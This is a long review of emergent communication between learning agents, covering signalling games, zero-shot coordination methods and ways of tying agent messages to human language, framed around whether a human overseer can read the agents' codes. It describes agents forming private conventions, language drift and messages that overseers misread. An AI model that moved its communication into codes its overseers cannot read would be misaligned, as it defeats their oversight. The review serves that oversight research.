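This weakens VanDrunen and Herrmann's method of letting the receiver practise with the right signals. In Model A, the designer and the receiver divided the world into the same 16 states. Suppose the second robot learns when to bring an extinguisher by practising with red lamps paired with camera images of burning rooms. If every fire in those images is bright, the network may link red to brightness, yet seem during practice to have learned code 1. The designer would discover the mistake only in a bright room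 without a fire or a smoky room without flames, so she should include such rooms in the practice.

### Messages with parts

In the urn model, signals have no parts. Even when researchers give urn learners messages with parts, the receiver may not learn what the parts mean. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) illustrates this with a professor's clothes. One sender signals "dress" or "suit" and another signals "red" or "blue". The receiver has a separate urn for each of the four pairs of words, so it learns to name the outfit every time without learning what each word means on its own.

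Now the second sender replaces "red" with the French word "rouge". A person who hears "rouge dress" still knows that the professor is wearing a dress. But the receiver has never encountered that pair of words, so it can't tell which of the four outfits to choose. If the outfits are equally common, a full message carries 2 bits. "Rouge" appears in half the rounds, and the receiver loses both bits in those rounds, so it loses 1 bit per round on average. A receiver that could interpret "dress" by itself would lose only half a bit on average. Freeborn builds on LaCroix, who used this kind of loss to show that standard receivers treat each combination as a single signal.

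Freeborn's simplest remedy is to give the receiver an urn for each word. After a success with "red dress", the receiver adds a ball for that outfit to both the "red" urn and the "dress" urn. But if it then chooses by drawing a ball from the two urns combined, it will often be wrong. In the long run, the "dress" urn holds equal numbers of balls for the red dress and the blue dress, and the "red" urn holds equal numbers for the red dress and the red suit, so only half of the combined balls are for the red dress.

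The receiver therefore needs a rule that exaggerates the lead of the best option, such as softmax. Suppose the two urns together hold 100 balls for the red dress, 50 for the blue dress, 50 for the red suit and none for the blue suit. With λ = 0.1, softmax picks the red dress 98.7% of the time. In Freeborn's simulation, such a receiver lost only about half a bit when the word changed.

He points out that this receiver is in effect a very simple neural network, with words as inputs and acts as outputs. He also describes a receiver that keeps urns for both words and combinations. It can preserve what it has learned about "dress", but only if it treats a new word as having no bearing on what the familiar words mean. If it treats "rouge dress" as entirely new, it loses about 1 bit, like the standard receiver, so being able to learn parts is not enough to prevent the loss.

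Freeborn's receivers are far simpler than the networks that play image games. Those networks, including the ones Vanderplaetse and colleagues studied, often fail to build messages from meaningful parts. When a receiver does learn parts, a designer needs to teach it much less. For messages that report one of ten states on one of ten floors, she could seed 20 words instead of 100 combinations.

An overseer faces another risk if the receiver learns only combinations of words. She may find that one of the sender's words always means "dress" and conclude that the receiver understands it that way too. She would then correctly predict how the receiver responds to familiar messages, but not how it responds to that word in a new combination.

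### Long messages for common things

People also expect common messages to be short, as frequent words tend to be in human languages (Zipf's law of abbreviation). *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found the reverse in neural networks. The networks gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and their messages in general were close to the maximum length.

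People save effort by being brief, but training doesn't penalize a network for extra symbols unless the designer makes it do so. The receiving network also seemed to tell long messages apart more easily. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for length, the messages began to follow Zipf's law. In *LazImpa* (2020), a "lazy" speaker trained to save effort and an "impatient" listener also developed an efficient code.

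Networks may therefore lack the sense of salience that people take for granted, or may have the opposite one. An overseer might assume that the scout's shortest signal means an ordinary, clear room when it means the rarest emergency.

### Partners that adapt to each other

Two urn learners influence each other only through signals, acts and rewards. Some networks, including those of Eccles and colleagues, learn the same way. But many designers let the receiver's errors adjust the sender's weights directly, as Dessì and colleagues did. Eccles and colleagues object that this effectively treats several agents as one. It also gives a network information about its partner's internal workings that an outside reader doesn't have.

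Even without this link, partners can adapt too closely to each other. In *Emergent Communication* (2022), Rita and colleagues split the training objective of a signalling game into an information part, which measures whether the sender's messages distinguish the inputs, and a co-adaptation part, which measures how well the receiver's interpretation fits those messages.

The co-adaptation error kept falling on the training inputs but began to rise on new ones. The information error did not diverge in this way. The messages therefore still carried what a good reader would need to identify the new inputs, but the receiver interpreted them less and less accurately.

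When Rita and colleagues gave co-adaptation less weight in training, the networks handled new inputs worse. Adapting to the receiver also pushed the sender towards a language that worked for inputs it had not seen. According to Kouwenhoven and colleagues' account of the study, limiting the receiver's overfitting instead produced more compositional and general codes.

An overseer may therefore interpret the sender's message correctly and still fail to predict what the receiver will do. In an unfamiliar room, she may understand from the scout's message that someone is injured, while the second robot, which learned the scout's habits in other rooms, fetches the extinguisher.

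## Using message costs and frequencies as common ground

Agents that train together pick up habits that nobody outside the pair shares. The effect is large in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports that agents trained by a leading self-play method averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners, but only 2.52 with agents from separate training runs. One agent hinted at a certain colour to make its partner discard its first card, but an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play its second.

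This failure can occur even in a tiny version of the game. In *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023), separate self-play runs learned different conventions, and agents with different conventions failed to coordinate.

A human overseer, like an agent trained separately, has to interpret a code she didn't help develop. She has little reason to expect to understand it if separately trained agents can't understand each other. When they can, their code must rely on something outsiders can discover, so she may be able to discover it too.

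Hu and colleagues (not the group that proved the urn theorems) call this task *zero-shot coordination*. Agents train separately, meet once and must cooperate without time to adapt. The designers' problem is to choose a learning method that everyone should use, for example when several firms build self-driving cars that will meet on the road but can't agree on conventions beforehand. The usual test of a method is cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs of that method.

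### Training with a relabelled partner

Hu and colleagues illustrate their answer with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A pair in self-play settles on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes these from each other, so two strangers who each pick one will match a ninth of the time and get 0.11 on average. If both choose the tenth lever, which stands out because no other lever has the same reward, they get 0.9.

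*Other-play* finds such options by using the game's symmetries. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the levers that pay 1. Let π¹ and π² be the two agents' strategies and J(π¹, π²) the average reward they earn together. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies π that maximises J(π¹, π²). Other-play instead looks for

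π* = arg max E[J(π¹, φ(π²))],

where E is the average over all symmetries φ, each equally likely. In words, it looks for the strategies that do best on average when someone has randomly relabelled the partner's. During training, each agent sees its own randomly relabelled version of the game, so the two can't come to rely on a label.

This is not yet enough for the scout and the second robot, because their three lamps are interchangeable. A random relabelling can turn any lamp into any other, and every code then succeeds a third of the time. Under other-play, the robots would do just as well by ignoring the lamps. To do better, they need signals that differ in a way strangers can recognise.

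### Cheap messages for common things

*Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) uses differences in how much messages cost to send and in how common states are, neither of which requires labels.

Suppose the scout's lamps have failed and it signals by turning on the spot. Standing still uses no battery, one turn uses 1 unit and two turns use 2. Clear rooms have a probability of 6/11, injured people 3/11 and fires 2/11. These probabilities follow a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first and the third is a third as frequent. All six signalling systems still produce the right act every time, but they now differ in how much battery they use on average.

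| Turns for a clear room | Turns for an injured person | Turns for a fire | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 7/11 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 8/11 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 10/11 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 12/11 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 14/11 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 15/11 |

The first code has an average cost of (6/11) × 0 + (3/11) × 1 + (2/11) × 2 = 7/11, less than half that of the last. An overseer who knows the costs and frequencies can work out this code before seeing any messages, by sorting the states from most to least common and the messages from lowest to highest cost. A separately trained robot can arrive at the same code.

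The cost must be low enough for communication to be worthwhile. If a success earns 1 and each unit of battery costs more than 0.5, two turns cost more than a rescued room is worth. The scout then does better to stand still when there is a fire, and the overseer will mistake the burning room for a clear one.

The method also stops working when two messages cost the same. Suppose the scout can only stand still, turn left once, or turn right once, and each turn costs 1. It can use left for an injured person and right for a fire, or the reverse, and both codes cost 5/11 on average. Two strangers choose the same code half the time. When they don't, they succeed only in clear rooms, so their average success rate is 17/22, or 77%.

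Other-play would treat the two turns as one message, which leaves only two messages for three states. The robots can then succeed in clear rooms and with injured people, which is 9/11 (82%) of the time. That is better than 77%, but they fail whenever there is a fire. Since standing still has no cost, the lowest-cost way to reach 82% is again to stand still in a burning room. Strangers can agree on such a code, and an overseer can predict it, but it has no separate message for fire, the emergency she may care about most. To avoid this, the designer needs at least as many cost levels as states.

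Ties in frequency between states cause the same problem. If all three states were equally common, every code in the table would cost 1 on average, and there would be no basis for choosing one.

### Discovering which messages are interchangeable

Other-play needs a list of symmetries, which someone has to supply. Bullard and colleagues' algorithm, Quasi-Equivalence Discovery (QED), builds the list from the codes that agents learn. Finding every symmetry of a game is computationally hard in general, but only those that lead to equally good and incompatible codes matter here. Separate training runs will tend to produce those codes anyway, so comparing the runs should reveal the symmetries. The algorithm works as follows:

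1. Start with an empty list, so that the first round is ordinary self-play, and train several pairs of agents separately.
2. Compare every two of the resulting codes and search for a relabelling that turns one into the other. If the match is close enough, add the relabelling to the list.
3. Train a new set of pairs with other-play, using the list.
4. Repeat until agents do about as well with strangers as with their own partners.

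If one scout turns left to signal an injured person and another turns right, step 2 shows that swapping left and right makes their codes identical. In step 3, each agent trains with partners whose left and right turns may be swapped, so it learns to rely only on how far the scout turns.

Bullard and colleagues tested QED on very simple networks with five goals to communicate, the most common of which came up 44% of the time. In one task, the sender had ten actions, each with a different cost. In the other, it had 17 actions but only five cost levels, with one action at the lowest level and four at each of the others. The agents encountered the costs only as a penalty during training. The table gives the average probability that the receiver assigned to the correct goal.

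| Training method | Ten costs, own partner | Ten costs, stranger | Five costs, own partner | Five costs, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 88% | 42% | 95% | 24% |
| Self-play, best pairs only | 96% | 96% | 96% | 57% |
| Other-play, given the symmetries | 96% | 96% | 93% | 93% |
| QED | 96% | 96% | 93% | 93% |

With shared costs, QED matched other-play without being given the symmetries, but it lost two or three points when agents played with their own partners. Both the costs and the unequal frequencies were necessary. QED succeeded with strangers 27% of the time without costs, and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, when goals were equally common.

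Designers can't rely on training to find the best code, even when there is only one. In the ten-cost task, shown in the first row of the table, ordinary self-play did worse with strangers than always naming the most common goal. Training often stops at a code that is nearly the best, because some mistakes add very little to the average cost. Swapping the messages for the two most common of the five goals adds about 0.22 units, while swapping those for the two rarest adds only 0.02. Bullard and colleagues got from 42% to 96% by discarding all but the best-performing pairs.

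QED needs this filter as well, because its search compares codes without considering their costs. If one pair uses one turn for an injured person and two for a fire, and another pair does the reverse, relabelling makes their codes identical even though one has a lower cost. QED would then treat the two messages as interchangeable and discard a difference that strangers could have used. Bullard and colleagues acknowledge that poor codes can lead QED to infer false equivalences.

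### A network in the overseer's place

Much of the same team had earlier tried costs and frequencies on agents with bodies in *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020). The sender was a simulated robot arm with four joints that had to use movement to convey up to ten intents, such as "yes" or "come here". Strenuous movements carried a penalty, and the frequencies of the intents followed a Zipf distribution. The researchers trained ten senders, each with its own receiver.

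They then added an observer that had not helped develop any of the codes. It learned from eight of the senders and had to interpret the other two. A human overseer would be in the same position, but the observer was a neural network and had far more practice than a person would get.

The researchers varied whether the original receivers in training and the outside observer saw the whole movement or only the energy it used. In some runs, the senders also learned to save energy on all intents before they started communicating. The table shows how often the observer named the correct intent from ten options. Always naming the most common intent would have been right 34% of the time.

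| Original receivers saw | Outside observer saw | No warm-up | Warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| whole movement | whole movement | 30% | 56% |
| whole movement | energy only | 61% | 56% |
| energy only | whole movement | 34% | 35% |
| energy only | energy only | 55% | 56% |

The study's introduction gives 34% as its first result for strangers. This result comes from a test in which the observer saw whole movements, but the senders had trained without a warm-up and with receivers that saw only the energy. Always guessing the most common intent would score the same, so the result is no evidence that the observer could interpret the movements. The introduction also attributes the best result, 61%, to training with a warm-up, but the detailed results list it under training without one.

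Without the warm-up, the observer did much better when given a single number than when given the whole movement, even though the movement contains that number. The movement also contains patterns specific to each arm, and an observer that learns those patterns from eight arms can't use them on a ninth. A human overseer might likewise learn more from an energy meter than from a video of the robot.

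Energy was a much better guide when there were few intents. With two, the observer could be right more than 99% of the time, but with five its best score was 76%, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common intent. Bullard and colleagues found that the most common of five intents kept the lowest energy throughout training, while the order of rare intents with similar frequencies kept changing. An overseer who relied on this ordering would therefore be less sure of rare messages than of common ones.

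### What people see that the agents do not

Bullard and colleagues (2021) write that focal points, the options people choose when they must match one another without talking, can't help in this setting because the agents share no labels for states and actions. In discussing other-play, Hu and colleagues similarly write that focal points depend on features that get their meaning from a shared background, and that zero-shot coordination assumes there are no such features.

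The game assumes that message costs and frequencies are the players' only common ground. That assumption suits two untrained networks, but not a human overseer who already associates red with fire. Costs and frequencies may lead the robots to one code, while her colour associations may lead her to expect another.

Suppose the lamps work again, and red uses the least power, yellow more and green the most. With the same frequencies as before, the code that uses the least power is red for a clear room, yellow for an injured person and green for a fire. Every pair of robots could learn this code separately, and any robot could then use it with a new partner without error. An overseer who assumed that red meant danger and green meant safety would send help to all the clear rooms and none to the burning ones. She could correct her mistake by reasoning about power use, but only if she knew that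 it affected the code.

The designer could also choose the costs, setting the scout's cost at 0 for green, 1 for yellow and 2 for red. Cost and colour would then favour the same code. In VanDrunen and Herrmann's terms, she would be adding negative natural salience that agrees with the overseer's associations. Unlike the bonus in their Model B, the cost depends only on the lamp, so she doesn't need a system that recognises the state of each room and checks the signal against it. But the resulting code depends on how often each state occurs. If the robots retrained in a building where fires were more common than injuries, yellow would come to mean fire.

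### Removing arbitrary signals altogether

Costs and frequencies help agents choose the same arbitrary code. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a training method meant to prevent such codes from forming. An agent trained this way interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had acted at random, but plans on the assumption that both will act sensibly from now on. If a partner in Hanabi says that a card is green, the agent learns that the card is green but does not infer that it is safe to play, because a random player would be just as likely to give the hint if the card were not safe.

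A small game shows the effect. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They gain 10 for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. Alice can use a light bulb as a free signal, give up 5 to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the animal himself, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob can decline to guess for a reward of 0.5.

In self-play, pairs learn to use the bulb and earn 10. Half of the pairs use "on" for the cat and half use it for the dog, so strangers earn 10 if their conventions match and lose 10 otherwise. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the bulb as random. Guessing is then worth 0 on average, so he declines to guess and takes 0.5. Alice does better to remove the barrier, which costs 5 and leaves them with 5, and they earn the same with strangers.

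Hu and colleagues prove that in games where players take turns, a given starting strategy leads to only one result, whatever the random details of training. Repeating the procedure brings back some inference in controlled steps. Level 1 agents interpret past moves as random play, level 2 agents interpret them as level 1 play, and so on.

Off-belief learning would not give the scout and the second robot a code. At level 1, the second robot ignores the turns, so the scout has no reason to use battery power on them, whatever it finds in the room. Its behaviour therefore carries no information for the second robot to interpret at level 2. Bullard and colleagues raise this objection to related methods that also build up from an uninformative first level. Off-belief learning suits agents that can show each other the facts, for instance by opening a door, and an overseer could then look through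 the door too.

The table gives the average scores Hu and colleagues report for two-player Hanabi. The last column shows each agent's score when paired with a bot trained to imitate people's recorded games.

| Method | Own partner | Stranger, same method | Imitation of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
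| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Other-play agents played well with one another but much worse with the model that imitated human play. Their training relabels the five colours, so it removes only conventions that treat some colours differently. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), other-play agents tend to hint a card's number to mean "play this card", which works however the colours are relabelled. One agent in the 2020 study used every colour hint to mean that its partner should play its fifth card. Agents trained the same way can share a habit that people don't, so agreement between agents that didn't train together is weaker evidence that people can interpret their messages than it seems.

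### Trials with people

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play on 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with each type of agent, and they averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The researchers used each deck of cards twice, with a different person and agent each time, and the other-play agent's team had the higher score on 15 of the 20 decks.

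In a larger trial, people gave an other-play agent low ratings as a teammate. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports that 241 people played four games with each of two agents, then answered questions about teamwork, including whether they understood the agent's intentions and found it predictable. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings. The other-play agent's ratings were similar to those of an agent with hand-written rules, although it had the best average score when paired with other kinds of AI agents. Across all the agents except one that played at random, this average score did not correlate significantly with people's ratings.

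Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained stand-ins for people on more than 100,000 recorded two-player games, then improved them with further practice. Off-belief learning averaged 21.04 points with these stand-ins and other-play averaged 13.91, while the stand-ins scored 22.76 with each other. The recorded games all came from one online community with its own conventions, and the paper leaves games with real people to future work.

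These results favour off-belief learning for teams that include people, but none of the studies asked a person to say what a message meant. Hanabi players can score points through their own knowledge of the game, and a participant who reports understanding an agent may be mistaken. Bullard and colleagues tested the cost-and-frequency codes only on networks, so no person has tried to read them. People could be tested on new messages without a phrasebook, because they should be able to work out the code from how common each goal is and how much energy each movement uses.

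## Tying the code to human language

Any two agents that can measure costs and frequencies can use them as common ground, but people share much more, including language. A human overseer already knows what "fire" means. Untrained robots don't associate the word with anything, so a designer who wants them to use the overseer's language has to build such associations into their training.

### Weighing reward against ordinary usage

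Most methods give the agents a second aim besides reward. In the simplest form, training looks for the code with the highest value of

R − λD,

where R is the task reward, D is the distance between the agents' messages and human usage, and the weight λ (lambda) sets how much that distance costs.

Suppose the building has four equally common kinds of room: one with an electrical fire, which needs foam; one with a burning wastebasket, which needs water; one with an injured person; and one that is clear. The scout can send "fire", "injured", "clear" or "sunset". D is the share of rooms in which the scout uses a word in a way no English speaker would. The last three columns give R − λD for three values of the weight λ.

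| Code | R | D | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words, with "fire" for both fires | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| "Sunset" for electrical fires, otherwise ordinary | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| All four words scrambled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

Any weight above zero rules out the scrambled code, because a code closer to English earns the same reward. Ruling out "sunset" takes a weight above 1, because using that word raises the reward by 0.25 and puts the code at a distance of 0.25 from English. The robots then speak plain English but have to guess whether each fire needs foam or water. It would be better to add "electrical fire" to the vocabulary. The robots could then succeed every time in plain English, and that code would score highest at any weight above zero.

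### Labelled examples

The most direct way to teach a word is to show what it names. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) added this kind of teaching to the two-photograph game that Bouchacourt and Baroni later found networks could win on random noise. In about half of its training rounds, the sender learned to label objects with a set of 100 names instead of playing the game. Both tasks shared a layer of the sender's network, so the naming training also affected the symbols it chose in the game.

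The agents still reached full success. The sender used 88 of its 100 symbols, up from 38 without the naming practice, and its symbols followed human categories more closely. When objects were grouped by the symbol the sender used most often for them, the share that belonged to the most common category in their group rose from 41% to 70%.

When the target was an object whose name the sender had practised (632 test pairs), the sender used exactly that name 47% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. A labelled example has an advantage over the bonus in VanDrunen and Herrmann's Model B, because the sender doesn't have to find the right signal by luck first. But the sender chose another symbol in more than half of these pairs, probably because the receiver could find the target either way.

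Lazaridou and colleagues then trained the agents to play with a different set of photographs and asked people to take the receiver's place. Each person saw two images and the word for the sender's symbol, and picked the image that seemed more related to it. The researchers used only pairs on which the trained receiver had chosen correctly. People chose correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If they either understood a word or guessed at random, they understood about 36% of the messages, since 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68.

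Most of the images did not show anything the sender had learned to name. It sent "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw that pair of images chose correctly. It sent "fence" for a patch of land, and eight of ten did. These associations work for someone who can see both images, but an overseer who saw only the word "dolphin" would think the image showed one.

### A penalty from a language model

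Labelled examples take effort to produce, whereas ordinary text is plentiful. A language model trained on text can estimate how probable any message would be as a piece of English. Havrylov and Titov (2017), in *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, used such estimates to penalise a sender for unlikely wording. For an image t, the penalty is

D = Σ q(m|t) × log₂[q(m|t) / p(m)],

where q(m|t) is the probability that the sender sends message m for that image, p(m) is the probability of m according to the language model, and the sum runs over all messages.

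The weakness is that p(m) is the same whatever the image shows. Suppose the scout uses the words "fire", "injured" and "clear" instead of coloured lamps, and the three words are equally common in English text. Under each of the six signalling systems, the scout always sends the same word for a given state, and the language model gives each word a probability of 1/3. The penalty is therefore log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits whether the scout calls a fire "fire" or "clear".

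The penalty would be zero if the scout ignored the room and picked words at random, with the same frequencies as in English text. Averaged over rooms, the penalty equals the information that the words carry about the room, plus a term for any mismatch between the scout's word frequencies and those of English text. The penalty therefore discourages communication as well as odd wording. When some words are more common than others, the second term favours common words for common states, as the message costs do in Bullard and colleagues' experiments. This produces ordinary English only if each state occurs about as often as its name does in English text.

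Havrylov and Titov warn that "red" might come to mean something else under this penalty. In their experiment, the receiver had to find one photograph among 128, and it succeeded 95.65% of the time without the penalty and 52.51% with it. A receiver trained on real human captions also scored 52.51%, which they take as a sign that the penalised language worked about as well as English. They did not ask people to read either code.

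Deleting the most important word from a message lowered the probability of the right image by 0.193 without the penalty and 0.258 with it, compared with 0.287 for human captions. The penalty thus made the messages more like English in one respect, by concentrating information in particular words, but those words could still have had the wrong meanings.

To keep the meanings as well, Havrylov and Titov trained another sender to write captions for a quarter of the training photographs while it played the game with the rest. Its captions were about as close to human ones as those of a sender that only wrote captions, scoring 0.590 against 0.594 on CIDEr, which measures overlap with human captions. The researchers give no success rate for the game in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the human wording made the receiver's task harder.

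### Language drift

The problem also arises for agents that start with the right words. Suppose the scout has learned ordinary English and then trains on reward alone. In a fire it happens to say "clear", and the second robot happens to bring the extinguisher. The reward makes both choices more likely in the next fire, and it gives the robots no incentive to return to the ordinary meaning of "clear". This loss of ordinary meaning through further training is called language drift.

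Drift can change the form of messages, as it did when the agents in *GlossoGen* had to save characters and stopped writing recognisable English. It can also change what the words mean without changing the form. A language-model penalty guards against changes in form but not in meaning. Early remedies for changes in meaning tied words to something outside the text, such as the images used in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Jason Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela, 2019). Havrylov and Titov had used captions in much the same way for agents that learned from scratch. Designers can also include labelled examples throughout training, or use examples instead of reward to train the part of the agent that chooses words.

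### Messages as points on a map

Language models represent words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which words with related meanings usually lie close together. *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces* (Tucker, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives agents' messages a similar structure. The messages are prototypes, a fixed set of tokens whose positions can change in training. Karten and colleagues later used these prototypes in their task of searching for a lost child.

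The map's order came from two features of the training. Random noise shifted each message on its way, so the receiver could mistake a token for one of its neighbours, and some mistakes reduced the reward less than others. In an image game with six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, confusing two animals or two vehicles still earned a reward of 0.75, while confusing an animal with a vehicle earned nothing. The agents therefore did better if the animal tokens lay close together and far from the vehicle tokens.

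The same pressure can lead to pooling. In one of the researchers' examples with three tokens, confusing the first two carries no penalty. Giving both the same position raises the average reward from 0.91 to 0.96, because the third becomes easier to tell apart. Noise therefore gives agents a reason to merge two states that call for the same act, whereas without it they merely have no reason to separate them.

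Tucker and colleagues first tested whether agents could understand people. They trained 120 teams, leaving one animal and one vehicle out of each team's training images. They placed the tokens at the embeddings of the class names, each reduced to three numbers, and added 100 labelled examples to the reward training. They cite *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (2020), by Ryan Lowe and colleagues, as one inspiration for combining labelled examples with reward training.

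Online workers then described images in their own words, and the researchers gave the receivers embeddings of these descriptions. For familiar kinds of object, receivers picked the right one of two images 70% of the time, compared with 93% when their own partner sent the message. For the two missing kinds, they were right only 56% of the time, little better than guessing.

The second test measured whether people could understand agents. The researchers trained five new models, this time letting the agents learn the tokens' positions in two dimensions. They trained the sender to use a separate token for each kind of object, so the agents developed only the arrangement of the tokens. Participants saw a map with eight tokens labelled in English and a ninth without a label, and chose which of two images the ninth token stood for. One image always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, and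 neither that animal nor that vehicle was among the eight labels.

| Map | Responses | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 294 | 49% |
| Model 2 | 301 | 76% |
| Model 3 | 296 | 70% |
| Model 4 | 300 | 79% |
| Model 5 | 305 | 74% |
| Embeddings from a language model | 597 | 66% |

The five models averaged 70%. Their lead over the language model's embeddings could be due to chance (p = 0.073). Without the first model, the lead is clear (p < 0.0001), but the researchers calculated this after seeing the results. The first model had also earned low reward in training and failed to separate animals from vehicles, so a designer could have rejected it without asking any human readers.

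This comes close to the strict test of readability, since participants had a phrasebook and had to interpret a message they had never seen. But the choice was easy because they only needed to notice whether the new token lay among the animals or the vehicles. The result doesn't show that anyone could tell a token for a cat from one for a dog. Participants also relied heavily on the English labels, and an overseer with an unlabelled map would have no starting point for interpreting the tokens.

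### Imitating a language model's messages

Large language models have made example messages much easier to collect. *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication* (Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues, 2024) introduces LangGround, a method that aligns agents' messages with embeddings of English sentences. Language-model agents first play a text version of the game and talk to each other in English, while researchers record what each agent saw, did and said. When a network in training later sees and does the same thing, a penalty pulls its message towards the embedding of the recorded sentence. Li and colleagues report that the resulting codes also work with unfamiliar teammates and in new states.

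A LangGround message is long. In the version that Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, each one takes 8,192 bits. Their own method, GLC, compresses messages to 32 bits. Du and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. GLC's training minimises

L = L_policy + λ_A L_align + λ_R L_recon + λ_C L_contra.

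The first term is low when the agents earn reward. The second is low when a message's embedding points in the same direction as the embedding of the recorded English sentence. The third measures how much of the sender's information a decoder fails to recover from the compressed message. The fourth is low when agents send similar messages at about the same time in the same episode, and different ones in other episodes. The three λs are weights, like the one in the robots' example.

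In one test, three "predators" searched a 5 × 5 grid for a stationary target they could detect only by standing on it. The table gives Du and colleagues' averages.

| Method | Steps to finish | Bits per step | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLC | 8.7 | 32 | 278 |
| Compressed messages, no tie to language | 10.6 | 24 | 254 |
| LangGround | 10.8 | 8,192 | 88,474 |
| Long messages, no tie to language | 15.0 | 8,192 | 122,880 |
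| No messages | 19.8 | 0 | 0 |

Du and colleagues measured readability without human readers. They compared each message's embedding with that of the sentence a language-model agent sent in the same situation, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. GLC scored 0.87 and LangGround 0.82. They also matched each message to the closest sentence in their recordings and measured word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. GLC scored 0.65 and LangGround 0.52. This matching always produces an English sentence, even for a meaningless symbol, so an overseer couldn't tell from the sentence whether the match was good.

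Both methods need recordings that cover the situations agents will meet. Du and colleagues varied this coverage in a larger version of the search. The last column below is a rough estimate of what GLC would score if it learned nothing about states without examples. This assumes that covered states keep the full score of 0.83 and that all others score 0.06, GLC's score in the smaller search without language training.

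| States with example sentences | GLC | LangGround | GLC if nothing carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the alignment extends to states without examples. But if their averages cover all states in proportion, their results show little sign of this when half the states or fewer have examples. The designer's problem with unlisted states would then remain, even if a language model wrote the list.

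### Teaching agents to describe what they see

Agents can also send words instead of vectors that resemble embeddings. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues wrote a small language for each game. In a hunting game, the messages gave the direction of any visible prey, such as "North". A hand-written program called the oracle could translate everything an agent saw into this language.

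The agents learned the language while they learned to play. One objective trained them to produce the oracle's description of what they saw. Another trained them to form similar internal representations of a description and the scene it described. Both also trained the parts of the network that processed what the agents saw, so the objectives could affect behaviour as well as messages.

Toquebiau and colleagues used five games to compare these agents with agents that developed their own codes. The games involved catching prey, gathering resources or moving to landmarks. Over seven runs of each game, the language-trained agents always finished with the best performance, though they learned slowly at first in one game. Their messages averaged 1.19 words, while the other agents sent two or four decimal numbers.

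Part of the gain came from learning the language rather than from exchanging messages. Agents that learned the language but couldn't communicate did better than agents with neither language nor communication. Learning the language also helped when every agent received the oracle's perfect descriptions. Learning to name the direction of prey apparently taught the networks to attend to it, which helps an agent catch prey even if it never communicates.

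### Does readability cost success?

Du and colleagues describe a "fundamental trilemma" among task performance, efficient communication and human interpretability, but experiments don't consistently show this trade-off. The table compares success with and without a tie to human language.

| Experiment | Tie to human language | Without the tie | With the tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrylov and Titov, one photograph among 128 | language-model penalty | 95.65% correct | 52.51% correct |
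| Lazaridou and colleagues, one photograph of two | labelled examples | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Du and colleagues, search without vision | alignment with recorded sentences | 10.87 steps | 9.13 steps |

Only Havrylov and Titov found a large drop in success, and they used the only method that directly penalises information. Their game was also harder to play in English. Telling one photograph from 127 others may take details that people leave out of captions but a private code can include. In the game with only two photographs, almost any difference is enough to tell them apart, and success was already at its maximum without the labels.

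The searching and hunting games are different because agents mainly need to share locations, for which people have short and exact words. These games are also hard to learn from reward alone. Restricting the agents' wording can't improve the best code they could find, but it can help them find a better one than they would have found by themselves. Toquebiau and colleagues also supplied part of the solution along with the language, since they deliberately gave their agents words for what mattered in each game.

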